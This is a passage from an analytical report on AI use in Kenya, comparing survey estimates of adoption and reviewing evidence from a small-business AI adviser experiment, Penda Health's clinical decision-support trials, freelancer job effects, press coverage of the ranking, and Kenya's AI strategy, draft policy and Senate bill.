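The most detailed figures for Kenya come from a survey of "digitally engaged" people by Nendo, a Nairobi research agency, and LOOKA, a consumer research platform. Nendo wanted to know about work and education, but many answers were about private life, as Wakoba reported in *Kenyans Turn to AI for Personal Advice via Chatbots* (2026). About 72% of respondents had used AI for emotional support or to talk through a personal situation, and 54.1% did so at least once a week. Almost half (46.3%) had used it for something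 they hadn't told anyone else, and 48.8% had used it to look for health information.

Nendo's 72% is nearly twice GWI's worldwide figure of 37.8% for advice, but Nendo asked whether people had used AI for advice, while GWI asked why they use AI. Someone who once asked ChatGPT about a quarrel with a landlord could say yes to Nendo without thinking of advice as a reason they use AI.

Nendo's respondents are also unusually keen users. In the previous 30 days, 84.5% had used ChatGPT, 66.9% Meta AI and 57.6% Gemini, and more than a third had used at least four assistants, which is probably more than most ordinary internet users need. In GWI's spring 2025 survey, 49.5% of online Kenyans had used ChatGPT. Growth since then may explain some of the difference.

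The result for Meta AI may help explain the gap between the 97.5% and the 8.7%. Kenyans can use it inside WhatsApp and Facebook, and 91.3% of Nendo's respondents had noticed or used an AI feature in one of those apps. If GWI's respondents counted such features as AI tools, the share reporting AI use could easily be near 100%. Microsoft's Windows records would include almost none of this use.

Students use chatbots to explain difficult ideas, prepare presentations and organise assignments, according to allAfrica's *AI Is Already in Kenya's Classrooms. Is the Education System Ready?* (2026). Teachers use them to draft lesson plans and quizzes. The article also describes a 2025 study of 137 educators from 13 Kenyan universities, who saw uses for AI in literature searches and teaching materials but worried about cheating, accuracy and over-reliance. The study didn't measure how many students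 use AI. Many younger pupils can't use it at school. A UNICEF-supported programme to connect 1,000 public primary schools to the internet had reached 363 by the end of 2025.

Small traders' questions are better documented. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Kenyan business owners received an AI adviser. They asked it most often about ideas for new businesses, managing money, and raising animals or crops. In examples from the paper's online appendix, a coffee vendor who sells on foot asks how to refuse credit politely, and a dealer in motorcycle parts wants to win back customers.

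Online freelancers in Nairobi sell services that chatbots can also perform. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, studied four of these services: writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development. Office staff use AI for writing, translation, data analysis and coding, according to Capital FM's *AI* (2026).

Companies mostly use AI for customer service, marketing, credit scoring and fraud detection, and many are still running trials. Capital FM reports that Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, uses it for customer care and fraud detection in its mobile money service, M-Pesa. allAfrica's *Four in Five Kenyan Organisations Surveyed Have No One Formally Responsible* (2026) describes a survey in which 99% of organisations used AI in some form. The survey is a poor guide to Kenyan firms in general because its 214 responses came from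 people at two business and technology conferences.

### Why might Kenyans online use AI so much?

Kenya's young population is the usual explanation for its high AI use, but it can't fully explain it. Thigo, the technology envoy, calls the country's young, digitally connected population its greatest advantage, according to allAfrica's *'Jobs Will Be Lost'* (2026), and younger people use AI more in nearly every survey. Worldwide, 89.4% of internet users aged 16 to 24 use AI. If Kenyans of all ages in GWI's sample used it at that rate, Kenya's score would still be only about halfway between the world average of 81.2% and its actual 97.5%. Nigeria's population is also very young, and its score is eight points below Kenya's.

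English is a less convincing explanation. It probably helps individual Kenyans, because the best-known chatbots work well in English and many Kenyans learn it at school. But the next three countries in GWI's ranking are the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Egypt, while Britain and the United States are below the world average. English is also an official language in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, but none of them matches Kenya, and young Ghanaians reported little use of ChatGPT.

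The claim about cheap smartphones is partly wrong. Almost all Kenyan internet users go online with a smartphone, but the mobile industry's own research lists the high cost of phones among the reasons others stay offline. Phone prices affect who gets online, but everyone in GWI's sample was online already, so low prices can't directly explain why nearly all of them use AI.

Free chatbots make high use possible in a country where many people couldn't afford a subscription. An assistant inside WhatsApp takes even less effort to use, because there is nothing to install or sign up for. Nendo's 91.3% somewhat supports this explanation, at least among keen users. Free tools can explain why a poorer country scores high, but not why Kenya comes first, since most other countries have the same tools.

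Online work is another plausible reason for Kenyans to use AI. Someone who transcribes interviews or writes product descriptions for foreign clients has an obvious use for ChatGPT. Latif's study of 52 freelancers shows that AI affects such workers, but it can't show how common they are. Online workers may also be overrepresented on paid survey panels, in which case their AI use would raise GWI's score but reveal little about other internet users.

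These explanations could all contribute to high use among online Kenyans. But none explains Kenya's lead over Nigeria, and an unusual panel could produce the same result.

### Swahili and local knowledge

For many Kenyans, a chatbot is useful only if it works in Swahili or a language such as Kikuyu or Luo. The evidence is mostly opinion. In the Nendo survey, 72.5% said AI advice felt as though it came from someone who understood Kenyan life, while 25.1% had received advice that didn't fit Kenyan culture or values. Wakoba also reports demand for better performance in local languages.

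These answers don't measure how accurate a chatbot is in Swahili. Nendo's respondents use AI a lot, so most of them presumably manage well enough in English. People who gave up on a chatbot because it handled their language badly are less likely to appear in such a survey. The business questions that Otis and colleagues printed are all in English too.

A model can write good Swahili and still give advice meant for another country. To address this, Otis and colleagues gave their AI adviser background on Kenyan small businesses. When asked how to raise money, it would suggest relatives or a *chama*, an informal cooperative, instead of venture capital. The developers of an AI tool for Nairobi clinics also gave it a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines.

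### An AI adviser for small businesses

Otis and colleagues ran their experiment between May and November 2023. Working with the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation, they recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for one year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

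After three initial surveys, the researchers randomly chose 322 owners to get free access to the adviser through WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 owners received a standard business guide. Giving both groups something made the comparison fairer, because people who get help from researchers may report better results out of politeness.

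The researchers then surveyed the owners four more times over about two months and combined their weekly and monthly revenues and profits into one index. The table shows the results in standard deviations, which measure how much businesses differ from one another. "Weaker" businesses were below the median before the experiment, and "stronger" ones were above it.

| | Effect of the adviser | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
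|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | None detected |
| Weaker businesses | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
| Stronger businesses | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

The average is close to zero because the two halves moved in opposite directions. The interval for all businesses also rules out a gain as large as the 0.5 standard deviations that other experiments found when people used AI for writing and customer support.

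The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. The interval for the stronger businesses' 15% gain includes zero, so the gain could be due to chance. The final version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, therefore says that they "may have benefited". The researchers' April 2026 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, is less careful and says that access to AI boosted their revenues and profits by 15%. The difference between the stronger and weaker halves is statistically significant, and the researchers had planned that comparison before they saw the results.

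The 2024 draft said weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The final version instead found that the weaker and stronger halves asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which reduced their margins. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

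This second account is plausible, and the detailed case histories support it. But it is less certain than the difference in results, because it came from a later analysis of messages and survey answers, not from a separate experiment.

The researchers also give conflicting figures for how many participants had already used AI. The 2026 article states that 80% had never used ChatGPT or another generative AI tool. But the table of participants in the appendix shows that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment, including 38% of the comparison group, who received only the guide. The table is probably more reliable, since it gives separate figures for both groups. If it is right, many owners in the comparison group already used ChatGPT, so the measured effects would be smaller than the effects of having AI rather than none.

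The 36% is striking because ChatGPT was less than a year old. The young, educated Kenyans recruited online had taken it up quickly, and a sample like this can be very different from the rest of the country.

The results cover two months, rely on owners' reports of their own income, and come from a model that is now far out of date. A newer model might give fewer generic suggestions, but it could not guarantee that owners would choose the right ones, and the researchers think that choice was what mattered.

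### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics, nearly all in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training instead of a doctor's degree. Penda's AI tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while the officer types notes. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can ignore. The officer must read a red alert before continuing, but still makes the final decision.

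NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool displayed a message in a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned 57 of its clinical officers to use the tool and 49 to work without it. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but the figures for the two groups add up to 39,579.

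A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used AI. In the main part of the study, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. We calculate from these figures that the doctors found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it.

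These error rates are high partly because the doctors judged strictly. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. This makes any single rating unreliable, but it wouldn't favour either group, since the doctors didn't know who had used AI.

A bigger problem is that they judged written records. AI Consult prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes, so some apparent errors may have disappeared because officers wrote down more, not because they treated patients differently. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had answers for fewer than two in five visits.

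OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Several authors worked for OpenAI and others for Penda. Both organizations had more interest in a good result than an independent group would have had.

A mostly different team then ran a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool still used GPT-4o, in a version from May 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and some Penda staff were again co-authors.

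The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days, for example because their symptoms did not clear up. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so they could not conclude that the tool helped.

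The AI group had a slightly higher raw rate of treatment failure but lower odds of failure after adjustment. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, for instance, the trial included 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the other. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages can mislead, so adjustment is reasonable. NPR reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, a description that doesn't show that the raw rate was higher with AI.

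The records did improve again. A panel of doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. The tool didn't change how often feverish patients received antibiotics, but spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

The panel also checked 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases and partly in another 57%. In the earlier study, errors fell further after Penda began using coaching and comparisons with colleagues to persuade officers to act on alerts. The later trial added no such encouragement, so low uptake may have hidden some of the benefit.

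Treatment failure was also rarer than the researchers had expected, which made any effect hard to detect. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to find a meaningful difference. The results therefore don't rule out a modest benefit, but they make a large one in the first two weeks unlikely. They may not apply to rural or public clinics, where care is often worse and a second opinion might help more.

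### What has happened to jobs?

In the Nendo survey, 91.2% said AI had made them more effective in their work or studies. James Turuthi, who chairs an association of Kenyan technology companies, told Capital FM that Kenyans use AI "faster than almost anyone on earth", but that its effect on how businesses make money is still catching up.

Workers also have reason to worry about their jobs. "The reality is jobs will be lost," Thigo said in a radio interview on 17 August 2026, adding that people who don't learn to combine AI with their job will be displaced. This was a forecast, not a count of jobs already lost. allAfrica also cited a World Economic Forum projection that 170 million jobs will appear and 92 million will disappear worldwide by 2030, but that projection includes causes other than AI and contains little about Kenya.

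The most direct evidence comes from freelancers, who have no employer to protect them if clients switch to a chatbot. Latif broke each of the four kinds of freelance work into tasks and estimated how far AI could automate each task, replace the worker or help the worker do it better. The model measures disruption, or how much the work changes, separately from vulnerability, or the risk of losing income.

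Disruption scored high in all four occupations. Vulnerability was lower and varied between them, partly because freelancers spend a lot of time on unpaid tasks. If AI shortens those tasks, freelancers can make up some of the lost pay, but only if they find enough paid work to fill the time saved.

Latif compared the model with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviews with 20 of them. The freelancers said their tasks had changed and competition was growing. How much they worried about losing work depended partly on whether they had learned new skills and found ways to use AI. The sample is too small to show how many Kenyan freelancers have lost income, and people who had already left the work would be hard to find.

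AI can increase competition even for freelancers whose work it doesn't replace. Latif cites research in which writers began bidding for programming jobs because ChatGPT made coding easier. Kenyan freelancers have often won foreign clients by charging less, and a chatbot may be cheaper still. Chatbots probably also put pressure on transcribers and on Kenyans who write essays for students abroad, since a student can get an essay from a chatbot in seconds. Outsourced customer service could be affected too, as it is the kind of work Safaricom has begun to automate. These effects are inferred from prices and from what AI can do, and there is no estimate here of how many jobs have been lost.

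Among Nendo's respondents, 43.6% were at least somewhat worried about how AI would affect their work or earnings over the next three years. About half thought AI was making opportunities in Kenya more equal, while about a quarter thought it was making them less equal. The business experiment gives some support to the view that AI makes opportunities less equal, because the owners who were already doing better seem to have benefited most.

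A monthly rate of AI use doesn't show these differences or how much anyone uses AI. An owner who lost money by following a chatbot's advice counts the same as one who made money from it. The rate can also miss people who are affected by AI but don't use it, such as the boy with the heart defect or a transcriber whose clients have stopped calling.

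## How have officials, campaigners and the press used the ranking?

Nearly every news report about the ranking correctly said that it covered internet users aged 16 and over. Mistakes were more common in headlines, comparisons with other countries and the conclusions officials and commentators drew.

### How the wording changed

Kemp's finding covers only people online, in 54 markets, over the past month. Two writers kept all three limits, while others were less exact. Chauque (2026) included them in the opening sentence of *Kenya tops global ranking for Artificial Intelligence use*, a story for the Mozambican site Maputo Fast Forward. Chesang (2026) included them in *Kenya tops the world in AI*, a column for The Standard, but not in its headline.

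| Report | Whose AI use | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabiswa, 1 May | Internet users aged 16 and over | "the world" | "each month" |
| Monayo, May | Online adults | 54 economies | "monthly" |
| Capital FM, 13 August | Internet users aged 16 and over | "globally" | Not stated |
| ITWeb Africa, August | Online adults | 54 countries | Past month |
| allAfrica, 17 August | "respondents aged 16 and above" | "countries covered" | Previous month |
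| Chauque, 18 August | Internet users questioned | 54 markets | Past month |
| Chesang, 2 September | Internet users aged 16 and over | 54 countries | Past month |

Capital FM reported on 13 August that the figure was for internet users, but did not say that the survey covered only some countries. Four days later, in a story that allAfrica republished, it compared Kenya with the "countries covered", but the sentence did not make clear that all the respondents were internet users.

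Nabiswa wrote of people engaging with "AI platforms", which sounds like ChatGPT or Gemini, but the 97.5% also includes the use of AI inside office software. ITWeb Africa called Kenya the world's "most active nation" for AI adoption, though it acknowledged near the end of the story that the survey doesn't measure how active anyone is.

Of the August reports, only Whitehead's included Microsoft's 8.7% alongside the 97.5%. Other journalists used Microsoft's data alone. TechCentral, a South African news site, wrote about South Africa's lead over the rest of the continent and put Kenya at "just 8.7%". Citizen Digital used the previous edition to report that Kenya led East Africa. Journalists have therefore used both sources for headlines that put Kenya in the lead, though over very different groups of countries.

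The Standard published both pictures of AI use within eight days. Chesang's column appeared on 2 September, and Kimaiyo (2026), *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, followed on 10 September. Citing the International AI Safety Report, Kimaiyo reported that adoption across Africa, Asia and Latin America was below 10%, and didn't mention the 97.5% figure. Stated that broadly, the claim also conflicts with Microsoft's estimates, which put Singapore at 60.9%.

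The clearest error about the 2025 ranking is in Kambua's *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition*, an article for the digital rights organisation CIPESA, which reported that 42.1% of Kenyan internet users were actively using "AI-powered technologies". That figure is for ChatGPT alone, as the headline of Dealfish's story about it made clear.

### Thigo's case for data centres

Nabiswa reported that Thigo backed the ranking at the April briefing and said Kenya's use of tools such as ChatGPT was "surpassing a lot of these first-world countries". Thigo argued that Kenya should therefore build more data centres "so we can handle our own data".

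The first claim is true of internet users if GWI's survey is right, but even GWI's numbers don't support it for whole populations. Once offline people are included, Kenya's score falls to about 47%, well below the scores of the United States and Britain, which hardly change.

The case for data centres doesn't depend on that comparison. Kenya has roughly 3 million AI users by Microsoft's estimate and 16 million by GWI's, and with either number it's reasonable to ask where their data goes. But a data centre in Mombasa or Nairobi wouldn't keep Kenyans' ChatGPT conversations in the country unless OpenAI chose to run its service there. To plan one, the government would need to know how much computing Kenyan hospitals, banks and software firms would buy locally, which the ranking doesn't measure.

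Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, lists other arguments for building locally: faster responses for African applications, lower costs for developers, and tools designed for African languages, farms and clinics. It also reports doubts about hosting AI data centres before Kenyans have reliable electricity and water.

The ranking was also useful for promotion. Nabiswa's story about the briefing also covers AI Everything Kenya x Gitex Kenya, a technology show that Thigo's office helped to organise and that was meant to bring investors to Nairobi. Investors would be interested in a country ranked first in the world for AI use.

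By August, Thigo was more cautious. In the interview that allAfrica republished, Thigo warned that the 97.5% did not mean Kenya had the most users, because it shows use relative to population. That is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is only partly right, because the percentage is relative to the online population. Thigo also said that adoption would bring economic gains only if Kenya invested in research, local capital and access to markets, and suggested that industries could share expensive computing facilities.

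Thigo also urged Kenyans to look at how they use AI and not only at the high adoption rate, according to allAfrica's second report on the interview. One of his three main concerns was that AI "may exclude a majority from opportunity" because it is changing so fast. That concern makes more sense in a country where about half of working-age people are offline than in one where 97.5% of the whole population already uses AI well.

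### Does heavy use call for more regulation?

Kambua argues that Kenyans have taken up AI faster than the state has learned to govern it. Kambua cites the ranking as evidence of the uptake and, to show that governance lags, points out that Kenya has no AI law in force and came 93rd in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index. Companies and public bodies don't have to assess the harm an algorithm might do before they use it, safeguards against facial recognition are weak, and there is little protection against AI-generated election misinformation.

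Kambua's main example is the 2024 protests against a finance bill. Young Kenyans organised partly through AI-generated graphics and satire. Internet access was disrupted across the country on 25 June, at the height of the protests. Between June and December, the national human rights commission documented at least 82 abductions and enforced disappearances. Kambua concludes that AI can strengthen both citizens and those who monitor them, and that Kenya needs a comprehensive law with limits on biometric surveillance.

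This argument doesn't depend on either the 97.5% or the 42.1% being true of the whole country. A camera with facial recognition can identify someone who has never used a chatbot, so surveillance would need rules even if hardly anyone used AI. A false video can mislead a voter who sees it on a neighbour's phone. High use among people online does make some risks, such as bad advice from chatbots, more urgent.

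Other writers have made the link with Microsoft's lower figure. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office* cites 8.1% for late 2025 as evidence that AI use is growing, then turns to the case for a regulator, as other stories do after citing 97.5%.

Monayo cited the 97.5% alongside the opposite worry, that regulation could threaten free speech. But the criticisms quoted in that article seem to be about a different law, probably the changes to Kenya's cybercrime law. One is an editorial from October 2025, four months before the AI Bill was published. The criticisms also mention penalties of up to 20 million shillings or 10 years in prison, while the AI Bill's prison terms go up to two years.

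### The thirsty data centre

Chesang used the ranking to raise a question about a $1.5 billion data centre that Amaco Energy Group, a Greek firm, has proposed in Mombasa. The centre would get its electricity from an offshore system running on liquefied natural gas. Chesang accepts that this may solve the power problem but says nobody has explained where the cooling water would come from. Chesang warns in the column that a large data centre can use millions of litres a day, and asks for rules on water, noise and environmental review before construction starts.

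Kenya's AI use has little to do with whether this argument is right, because the centre's customers could be anywhere in the world and its water needs would depend on its size and cooling system. It might need far less fresh water than Chesang fears if it cooled its servers with seawater or reused water in a closed system. The concern is still a good reason to ask the company about its water use before it builds.

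The energy argument is a less convincing objection to this project. Chesang reports that the spare capacity in Kenya's power system fell from 21% in January to 3.3%, and that the country plans to double its imports from Ethiopia to 400 megawatts by December. These numbers matter for any data centre that connects to the grid, but the Mombasa one would be off the grid if Amaco builds it as proposed.

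### The strategy, the draft policy and the bill

The ranking can't have led to Kenya's AI strategy or its AI bill, because both are older than the 97.5% figure. The government launched its National AI Strategy 2025–2030 in March 2025, before Kenya first topped the ChatGPT table, and Senator Karen Nyamu's AI Bill came out two months before the Digital report. Journalists later presented the ranking and the plans together, and ITWeb Africa wrote that the high adoption rate "aligns with" the push for regulation.

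The strategy's priorities include infrastructure, data, research, ethics and investment. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi (2026), compared four countries and listed Kenya and Rwanda as having adopted national AI instruments. Carrying out the strategy is harder than adopting it, and the International Science Council (2026) notes that most funding for AI research in Kenya still comes from foreign grants and multinational companies.

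The draft Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy would build on the strategy in more detail. According to ITWeb Africa, it proposes a national steering committee, a regulatory council, a public registry and a programme for AI in African languages. A new Kenya AI Safety Institute would test models and track incidents. Techpoint Africa describes sovereignty as a theme of the draft, meaning Kenyan oversight of the data and computing facilities that AI depends on. Thigo's argument for data centres is similar.

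Reports disagree about the policy's progress. In August, ITWeb Africa and Chauque reported that the public consultation had closed. But on 10 September, Kimaiyo quoted Emmanuel Kata, of the government's ICT Security Directorate, as saying that officials were still validating the draft. Kata said public participation would begin once the ministry's two top officials had approved it. The earlier consultation may have been on a working draft, with the formal one still to come. Kambua had expected the policy to be in place by July 2026.

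The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) dates the bill's publication to 19 February and its first reading in the Senate to 2 April. Later that month, the bill went to the Senate's committee on information and communication technology, which invited public comments (Ngugi, 2026, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*).

Nyamu's bill would create an AI Commissioner who could register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints. It would ban the most dangerous systems and impose strict duties on high-risk ones in areas such as health care, policing and elections. Fines could reach 5 million shillings (about $38,000) or a percentage of a company's annual turnover.

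The committee rejected the bill in October. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that its members thought the penalties and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young industry. The 97.5% figure doesn't address that objection, because it measures how many people use AI, and the committee was worried about the much smaller number who build it. Ngugi thought the concern was reasonable but pointed out that rejecting the bill leaves Kenya without a dedicated AI law. The Data Protection Act of 2019 covers only some of the same issues.

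On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill. That recommendation is not a final vote, and Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on a site that tracks parliament, lists the bill at second reading with no recorded vote. The government has not yet finished the national policy that the committee favoured over the bill.

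### How the choice of figure changes the priority

Suppose a ministry wants to help 1,000 typical working-age Kenyans benefit from AI. An official who mistakes the 97.5% for a share of everyone will conclude that 975 of them already use it. The official would then have good reason to fund lessons in checking a chatbot's answers, protection for children and somewhere to complain when AI causes harm.

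Someone who starts from 8.7% will see 87 AI users and 913 non-users in every 1,000 people, and will probably want to spend money on electricity, phones and internet access. Microsoft tends to frame the problem this way. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) notes that the company's researchers treat access to electricity as a foundation for everyday AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* warns that the gap between richer and poorer countries could determine who benefits from AI for decades.

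The two officials would disagree less if they first asked how many of the 1,000 are online. With the estimate of 48%, and assuming that GWI would also count everyone Microsoft counts, the group divides like this:

| Group | People | What might help them |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 520 | Electricity, an affordable phone and data, basic digital skills |
| Online, AI users by both measures | 87 | Better AI skills and safeguards |
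| Online, AI users only by GWI's measure | 381 | Better AI skills and safeguards |
| Online, not AI users by either measure | 12 | A reason to try AI, and help getting started |

The sources disagree only about whether 381 people use chatbots. Those people are already online, so they don't need internet access. The 520 people who are offline need access before training, because a ChatGPT course is of little use without a phone.

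The two priorities are therefore compatible, even though the two estimates can't both be accurate. These priorities mostly concern different people, and where they overlap, the same spending can serve both. Basic digital skills help people get online and use AI well. Safeguards can also protect people who are offline, such as a farmer denied a loan by an AI credit-scoring system.

How to divide the money would depend on each measure's cost and benefits, which neither percentage shows. There may not be much money to divide. Kihaki's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* reports that the government has no dedicated budget for AI.
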